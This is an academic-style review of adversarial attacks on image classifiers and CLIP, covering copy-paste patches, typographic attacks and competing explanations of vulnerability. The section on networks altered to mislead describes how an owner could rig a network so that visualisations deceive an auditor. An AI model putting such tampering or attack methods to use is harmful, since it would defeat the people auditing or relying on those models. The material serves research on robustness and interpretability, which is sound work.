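Ordinary adversarial perturbations look like noise, so they rarely suggest an object to paste into an image. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made perturbations that people can describe. They changed the activations in a hidden layer of the image generator BigGAN instead of changing pixels directly. BigGAN turns the altered activations into a patch, which tends to contain shapes and objects because it learned to draw them.

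Let $\delta$ be the change to the generator's activations and $A(x,\delta)$ the photograph with the resulting patch pasted in. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(A(x,\delta),\,t)\right] + R(\delta),$$

where the average, as for other adversarial patches, covers many photographs, positions and transformations. The term $R$ penalises noisy pixels. It can also include three terms that disguise the patch, by rewarding it for looking realistic, for resembling some definite class, and for not resembling the target class when viewed alone.

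To diagnose a ResNet-50, Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms and looked for patterns in the patches. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

This is stronger evidence than the generated patch alone, which might have worked because of a faint pattern that people overlook. A natural photograph is unlikely to contain the same pattern. The effect is also hard to achieve by chance. In a separate test with random target classes, even pasting in pictures of the target class produced an average confidence in that class of only 0.24%.

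The reported examples are selective. Casper and colleagues present four copy-paste attacks and tried up to ten natural patches for three of them. For each attack, they show the six images out of 50 on which it most raised confidence in the target class. The bee and traffic light examples therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is.

The generated patches are fairly robust. Casper and colleagues printed the best ten of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 31% but varied greatly between photographs.

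### Automating the search

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes the earlier copy-paste attacks as simple proofs of concept that relied on human trial and error. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, had replaced the person with a search called SNAFUE:

1. Generate ten adversarial patches for a chosen pair of classes, as before.
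2. Record the activations they cause in the network's last hidden layer.
3. Compare these with the activations caused by 265,457 candidate pictures, nearly all of them natural, and keep the 300 most similar. Leave out any picture for which the target is among the network's top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

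SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet attacks known to its designers. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, which gave 50,000 patches. Of these, 6.9% changed the label to the target class on at least half of the photographs. As a control, they cut patches from pictures of the target class and selected the same proportion of the best ones. Of the control patches, 10.4% met the same standard, so patches that the network did not recognise as the target worked about two thirds as often as pieces of the target.

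Some of the weaknesses seem to come from the training data. For example, adding a cat to an envelope made the network predict "carton". Other weaknesses seem to come from the network's representations, as when black-and-white birds made it predict "killer whale".

The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. In 100 attacks meant to turn clothing into vehicles, traffic lights or street signs, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, whereas the generated patches usually did. Even if the network's last hidden layer represents a natural and a generated patch similarly when each is viewed alone, the two may have different effects inside another picture.

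The designers also tested whether such tools help people find a known flaw. They compared SNAFUE with eight other tools on networks in which researchers had planted backdoors (also called trojans). SNAFUE and the generator-based patches were the most successful overall. This is a fairer test than explaining an ordinary network, because the researchers know which flaw the tools should reveal.

Gandelsman and colleagues started from written descriptions of CLIP's units. They approximated each unit's effect on the output, through the later attention layers, as a single direction $r_n$. CLIP represents text in the same space, so they could write this direction as a sum of word directions, with a weight $\gamma_{jn}$ for word $j$. Let $v$ be the direction from the correct class to the wrong one. They scored each word by

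$$\sum_n \gamma_{jn}\,\langle v, r_n\rangle ,$$

summing over the 100 units most relevant to the choice. A word scores highly if it features strongly in units that push towards the wrong class. A language model then wrote scenes that combined high-scoring words with the correct class, and an image generator drew them.

The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes. The middle columns are controls. One uses descriptions of random units, and the other uses only words that CLIP's text encoder places close to $v$, with no units involved.

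| Object shown and wrong answer | Random units | Similar words | Relevant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The descriptions clearly contain information about CLIP's weaknesses, except perhaps for birds and frogs, where the results varied too much between runs to separate the last two columns. But 77% to 95% of the images failed to fool CLIP, so the descriptions are more useful for predicting which errors are likely than whether a particular image will fool it. The process was not fully automatic, because the researchers removed images that lacked the correct object or included the wrong one.

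### Editing features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also test a description by changing the activations directly. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a representation $\phi$ as a few active features out of many, here 24,576, each with its own direction $d_j$:

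$$\phi \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Most of the activations $a_j$ are zero. To suppress feature $j$, the researchers subtract $a_j d_j$ from $\phi$ and leave everything else in $\phi$ unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

In a CLIP model, Stevens and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they reduced the feature's activation for a picture of a blue jay, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Unlike pasting an object into the picture, this edit shows that the chosen direction affects the answer. However, the edited activations may not match those of any real image. The researchers also found their examples by exploring the features by hand, and they report mostly individual cases.

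*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports less clear results from testing features in a network that identifies aircraft. Blurring the parts of an image where a feature was active reduced the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random parts did. Suppressing the feature itself had a much smaller effect and never changed the final answer. The features marked important places in the image, but the network's decision did not depend on any one of them. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still calls it a central challenge to establish what an individual concept represents.

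Attacks that use written words have given more consistent results. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) notes that CLIP models were still vulnerable to these attacks four years after Goh and colleagues' work. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected features gave the best defence at the time. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) extended these tests to five CLIP variants and four benchmarks. Suppressing the components that respond to text restored object recognition under attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

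In these experiments, adding text causes the error and suppressing the text-reading components removes it. Together, these results are much better evidence for the explanation than a successful attack alone. They do not show that the defence would withstand an attacker who optimised pixels against the modified model.

### Networks altered to mislead

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the network or the method of interpretation. Geirhos and colleagues showed how the owner of a network could do so with the circuit that made a feather unit look like a doughnut unit. Let $F$ and $D$ be the activations of the feather and doughnut units, and let $E$ be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes

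$$\mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)).$$

If $F$ is 6, $D$ is 4 and $k$ is 1,000, the output is 6 for a photograph and 4 for a synthetic picture. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so the circuit treats the image as synthetic throughout the optimisation. Geirhos and colleagues could make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a fixed pattern.

Their second method adds units with a bias so negative that no training photograph activates them, and it needs no classifier to detect synthetic pictures. Gradient ascent produces much larger activations than photographs do, so it eventually switches these units on, and they determine what the picture shows. The researchers made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

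A company could use either method to hide something from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this is a realistic threat. Using photographs instead of synthetic pictures would not fully solve the problem, because Srivastava and colleagues were able to manipulate those too. Sparse autoencoder features may also be vulnerable. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that changes to the input could switch off features with clear meanings, although it tested language models.

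An auditor who trusted the visualisation would run a copy-paste test by pasting a doughnut into a photograph. The circuit would still process the result as a photograph, so the unit would not respond to the doughnut. The auditor would learn that the description was wrong, but not that the unit responds to feathers, and could easily miss a real weakness that involves them.

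## Why small perturbations change hidden units so much

Szegedy and colleagues calculated stretching factors for AlexNet. According to the linearity argument, many tiny changes add up to a large one. Neither the factors nor the argument explains which differences between images a trained network enlarges, or why other networks often enlarge the same ones.

Researchers have since offered three explanations. One is that faint patterns in the training data, which people overlook, may predict the label. Another is that many features may have to share a few dimensions in the hidden layers. The most recent is that the set of images a network assigns to each class covers far more of pixel space than real photographs do.

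### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns help predict the correct label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a visible tail or ear over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

In their definition, a feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

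$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Suppose $y \cdot f(x)$, the label (±1) times the feature's value, averages 0.3 on ordinary images and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. The average falls to −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong class on average.

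Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with Gaussian distributions. Suppose each "image" is two numbers. In the positive class, the first number averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The negative class has the same standard deviations, but its averages are −1 and −0.1. The best classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score $x_1 + 40x_2$. A typical positive example scores 5. Lowering the second number by 0.2 reduces the score by 8, to −3, and changes the classification, while lowering the first by 0.2 reduces the score by only 0.2.

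The classifier is right to rely on the second number, which predicts the class more reliably on ordinary data. But this makes the classifier vulnerable, because the second number naturally varies so little that a change can be large compared with that variation and still be small by the attacker's measure. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training in this setting acts like adding noise in every direction, which mainly reduces the weight on numbers that naturally vary little.

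### Learning from mislabelled images

To find out whether real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image and choose a wrong class $t$.
2. Perturb the image slightly, so that a standard network classifies it as $t$.
3. Label the perturbed image $t$. To a person, it is simply a mislabelled picture.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

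In one version they chose the label $t$ at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave every image of a given class the same wrong label. Under the fixed rule, visible shapes and colours are misleading, and a network that learned from them would do worse than chance on the test.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a simplified ImageNet |
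|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained something about class $t$ that also holds for real pictures of $t$.

This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar images should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

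### Objections and replies

The perturbations might instead contain weak traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten features from a robust linear classifier. After training on the random-label set, a new linear classifier restricted to those features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so visible features explain part of the 63.3% in the table. After training on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% in the table is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the random-label result.

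Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. The method attacks one network $f$ while requiring ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, to keep giving the correct answer. It minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack fooled its own target almost as often as PGD did, but its images hardly ever fooled a newly trained network. They also taught a new network nothing about real images:

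| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on fixed-rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fit almost every training label, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

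*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that such errors exist and says that the original paper never claimed non-robust features were the only cause. It adds that Nakkiran's adversarial images do not transfer to other networks, and that training on them does not teach a network to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful patterns. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. Non-robust features explain the adversarial examples that PGD tends to find, but a network without those features could still have other adversarial examples.

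The definition of a non-robust feature is a further difficulty. Nakkiran objects that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real images. For example, one could take a feature that measures fur and add a strong response to a pixel pattern that never occurs in photographs. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) discusses the same definition, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that it covers combinations of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They reply that a network could not have learned to classify real images from useless patterns, so their experiment supports a stronger claim than their definition requires.

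### Are the patterns real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a pattern is truly useful only if networks benefit from it under several kinds of training. They started with unrelated pictures and altered each one until a standard network's representation of it matched that of a training image. They made a second set the same way with a robust network. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and trained networks to recognise that two altered copies came from the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise.

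For each of the four training methods, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy after training on images from the robust or standard network by the accuracy after training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images from the robust network and 0.307 for images from the standard one. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Non-robust features worked well only when training used labels, so Li and colleagues described them as shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

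The test may measure how noticeable a pattern is as well as how useful it is. In the non-robust images, the visible content is unrelated to the label. A network trained to fill in missing patches will mostly learn the visible content, because that is what fills the patches. This training gives it little incentive to learn a faint pattern that matters only for the label. The result is evidence against the idea that the patterns are in the data and any network will find them, but it does not show that the patterns carry no information about real classes.

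Another result from the same paper is harder to reconcile with the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that ordinary training on images restricted to robust features gives good robust accuracy. This implied that removing fragile patterns from the data would remove much of the vulnerability. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and found an accuracy of at most 18.93% at an L2 budget of 0.5, so cleaning the data in this way leaves most of the vulnerability in place. They also found that data augmentation changes the results considerably.

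This explanation is weakest where it moves from the data to the hidden units. The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain predictive patterns, but it doesn't show how a hidden layer represents those patterns or why it responds to them so strongly.

### Superposition and interference

The superposition explanation begins inside the layer. Suppose that a layer represents each feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1, so that its activations are

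$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The network reads the strength of feature $j$ by taking the inner product with $v_j$:

$$\langle v_j, h\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \langle v_j, v_i\rangle .$$

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ such directions. If the network represents more than $m$ features in that layer, some of their directions must overlap.

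On ordinary images the interference is usually small because few features are active at once. Suppose a feature overlaps with each of a hundred others by 0.05. An image that activates three of these at full strength adds 0.15 to the feature's reading, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels errors of that size. An attacker who raises all hundred by 0.1 adds 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linearity argument, with features in place of pixels.

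Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbations exploit the overlap best. Their simplest networks receive evidence for several classes, squeeze it through a narrow layer, and must name the class with the most evidence. Suppose there are five classes, one input for each, and two hidden units. The network might place the five class directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. To push an example from class 1 to class 2 as efficiently as possible, the attacker should change input $i$ in proportion to

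$$\langle v_i,\, v_2 - v_1\rangle = \langle v_i, v_2\rangle - \langle v_i, v_1\rangle .$$

| Input | Overlap with class 2 | Overlap with class 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Class 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Class 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| Class 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Class 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

The inputs for classes 3 and 5 change most, although neither class is involved in the error. The perturbation would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the inputs.

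For example, if the evidence is 0.5 for class 1, 0.3 for class 2 and zero for the rest, the scores of the first two classes are 0.593 and 0.455, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.13 changes these scores to 0.488 and 0.495, so the network chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If the five directions were at right angles, the evidence for class 3 could not have affected either score.

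The formula applies to two classes. In this arrangement, moving from class 1 to class 3 passes through the region of class 2, so, as Stevinson and colleagues note, an attacker aiming for class 3 may also have to deal with other boundaries.

### Tests in synthetic networks

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero.

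Because these networks are linear, the gradient that PGD follows comes from the same weights as the formula, so the close match mainly confirms the algebra. Square Attack is a better test because it uses no gradients, and its perturbations still had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

Giving the layer as many dimensions as there were classes removed the overlap, and none of 1,000 attempts then changed the network's answer without also changing which class had the most evidence. Adding classes brought the vulnerability back. With two hidden units, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five hidden units, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. These results show that superposition causes adversarial examples in these networks.

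The formula also accounts for transfer. It depends only on the inner products between directions, so two networks with the same angles between their features have the same best perturbation, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles through the training data, by changing which inputs tended to be active together:

| Inputs in the training data | Effect on the class directions | Attacks that transferred |
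|---|---|---|
| Independent | Different in each network | 5% |
| Active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Each active with its neighbours in a ring | Nearly the same in each network | 98% |

Networks with no shared patterns in their data ended up with different arrangements, and an attack that exploited one arrangement usually failed on another.

### Interference in image classifiers

To test whether this carries over to images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared these changes with the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because an attack changes those scores by design. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under PGD at 2/255.

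| Width of the last hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on larger problems as the layer widened from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number, from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, produced a high correlation without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that an ordinary transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

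Some of this correlation follows from the design. When the last layer has only two units, all ten class scores depend on two numbers. Any perturbation that moves an image from "truck" to "car" must also change the other eight scores, in roughly the pattern set by the class directions. The correlation shows that overlap influences the side effects of an attack, but not that overlap makes the attack possible.

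The bottom row of the table is the most serious problem. Widening the layer from two units to ten removed the need for overlap, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. About 15% of the wider network's correct answers remained correct under attack, compared with 20% for the narrowest network. In the synthetic networks, the same change had eliminated adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat row differently. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, and they argue that accuracy under PGD should have fallen too if adversarial examples were just a symptom of a weaker network. The argument is reasonable, but the same numbers suggest that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause of vulnerability in these transformers. Overlap in earlier layers might be. The paper claims only that superposition is a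 sufficient cause, not a necessary one, and the synthetic results support that claim.

### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, training a network to be robust should reduce superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests this prediction first in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues introduced these networks in 2022 and suggested the link between superposition and adversarial examples.

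When features were rarer, the toy networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis added adversarial examples to the training data, the networks packed in fewer features. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

The amount of superposition only partly explained vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Vulnerability seems to depend on how the features overlap as well as how many there are.

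No one can count the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden layers of ImageNet ResNet-18s that had received different levels of adversarial training. An autoencoder that may use only a few features at a time should reconstruct a layer less accurately when the layer contains many overlapping features. With the same number of active features allowed, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks.

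They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on ordinary and attacked images:

| Part of ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump from 126 to 351 under PGD is what one would expect if the attack works by activating many interfering features at once.

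### How far to trust the autoencoders

Lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean less superposition, because activations are also easier to reconstruct when a network represents less about each image. Robust networks may well represent less, since they are less accurate on clean images, and Chen and colleagues found that the units in these networks match fewer objects and more colours and textures. Gorton and Lewis adjusted for differences in the mean and spread of the activations, but two layers with the same mean and spread can still vary along very different numbers of directions. They write that they could think of no other change that would lower the error, but simpler content could be one. Reconstructing the same activations with a fixed number of principal components would help to test this, because that method assumes nothing about overlapping features.

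The number of active features may also jump because an autoencoder trained on activations from ordinary images needs more features to describe any unusual representation. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it can move the representation a long way. FGSM barely changed the number of active features in the last stage, which suggests that the number depends on how far the attack moves the representation.

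Gorton and Lewis's description of the network also appears to contain a mistake. It gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 for its final width. The difference matters because the amount of overlap depends on how many dimensions the features share. The autoencoders had eight features per dimension, so the 351 active features in the last one would be out of either 4,096 or 16,384.

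Autoencoder features preserve much of the attack's effect. In a small test on a CLIP model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The attacks had reduced accuracy to zero, and the replacement raised it to only 1% or 2% in three of the four layers tested and to 11% in the last. If the autoencoders had discarded the perturbation's effect as noise, accuracy should have recovered much more.

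Robustness may not reduce superposition in every network, although the title of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) takes the reduction as given. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features networks of different widths had as adversarial training became stronger. Among single-layer networks trained on MNIST, narrow ones lost features and wide ones gained them. This counts against the prediction that adversarial training always leaves a network with fewer features. It does not refute the link between interference and vulnerability, because a wide layer can hold more features without much extra overlap.

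### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, leave hidden layers aside and examine the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They define this class region as

$$\left\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\right\},$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident of the class.

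They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If they vary in two directions with variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2.

| Set of CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio |
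|---|---|
| One class, as assigned by a standard network | About 3,060 |
| One class, as assigned by the most robust networks | About 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | About 10 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave an estimate of about 20 dimensions for the photographs. The pattern is similar in larger images. A standard ResNet-50's class regions had ratios above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's regions were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

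Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region that spreads in nearly every direction must come close to every image. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. It is about 509 when $d$ is 20, and 2 when $d$ is 3,060.

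The simulation illustrates the trend, but its distances are larger than the tiny ones in real attacks. The squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times that of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255.

The trend also held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and searches from random noise moved further to reach them. Only samples from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks were recognisable. In one such network, the regions for horses, dogs and deer had ratios of about 80 to 140, and samples from them looked like the animals.

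This evidence is only correlational. Adversarial training changes much else in a network, and Salvatore and colleagues did not test whether lowering the dimension alone increases robustness. One of their networks also fits the argument poorly, because it had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though the participation ratios of its class regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its regions still spread in almost every direction.

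The sampling of the regions is the weakest step. A class region has all 3,072 dimensions in any continuous network, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and each search starts from noise that already spreads evenly in every direction. A standard network needs only a slight change to reach 90% confidence, so its samples stay close to the starting noise. In a robust network the search moves further, and the samples lose more of the original spread. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily a perturbation can change the network's classification, which is what the dimension is supposed to explain.

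### Why fewer dimensions hurt in one case and help in the other

Stevinson and colleagues find that a network is more vulnerable when a hidden layer has fewer dimensions, which limits how many features can avoid overlapping. Salvatore and colleagues associate fewer dimensions with robustness, but the dimensions they count are the directions in which an image can vary while the network still confidently assigns it to the same class.

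A classifier whose hidden layer has only one dimension can still have classes that each cover a large part of the image space. If its single hidden unit is a weighted sum of 3,072 colour values, an image can change in 3,071 independent directions without affecting the unit. More generally, a linear layer with $m$ units is unaffected by changes in at least $3{,}072 - m$ directions. A very narrow layer can therefore cause both interference between features and very large class regions.

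### Which explanations are compatible

The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are compatible. Faint patterns in the data may be among the features that a network packs into overlapping directions, and the data also influence which directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues present their superposition account as a complement to earlier ones, but they disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that fragility depends on the pattern and the permitted perturbations. In the superposition account, the same pattern could be robust in a network that gives it a direction of its own and fragile in one that does not.

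Large class regions could result from either cause. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features do not explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks. But a network that stopped relying on faint patterns would also stop confidently classifying images that contain only those patterns, and that alone would shrink its regions. The dimension of a class region may therefore describe a network's vulnerability rather than be a separate cause of it.

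The predictions differ more clearly when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change | Non-robust features | Superposition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove fragile patterns from the training images, then train normally | Much more robust | Still vulnerable if features overlap | Little robustness under AutoAttack |
| Widen the hidden layers and keep the same images | Little change | More robust | Almost no change when only the last hidden layer widens |
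| Train adversarially | Less reliance on fragile patterns | Less overlap between features | Lower autoencoder error, but more features in some wide networks |

The dimension account makes no definite prediction about the first two changes. It does predict that any method that reduces the dimension of class regions towards that of real photographs will make a network more robust, even if the network isn't trained on adversarial images.

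The explanations also differ in whether they predict transfer, where an adversarial image made for one network fools another. Large class regions imply that every image has an adversarial version nearby, but not that the same version should fool two networks. Non-robust features predict transfer when two networks have learned the same patterns, and superposition predicts it when their features lie at similar angles. Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network and no others. This is compatible with both non-robust features and superposition, since the perturbations could exploit either a network's random errors or feature angles peculiar to that network.

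The type of training also affects transfer. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a network trained with labels and one trained without, even when both were ResNet-50s. This suggests that training on the same images is not enough to produce shared weaknesses. The training goal may affect which patterns a network learns or how it arranges them, which would make attacks less likely to transfer.

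A better test would hold the images and the training goal fixed and vary only the angles. Stevinson and colleagues came close to these conditions when they adapted a transformer, pretrained on millions of other images, to CIFAR-10. Its class directions ended up almost evenly spaced, but in a different order in each training run. If attacks exploit interference in the last layer, they should transfer poorly between runs. If they exploit shared patterns in the data, they should transfer well. The transformers would need to be pretrained separately, because networks that share their early layers are likely to share weaknesses anyway. Stevinson and colleagues report transfer rates only for their synthetic networks.
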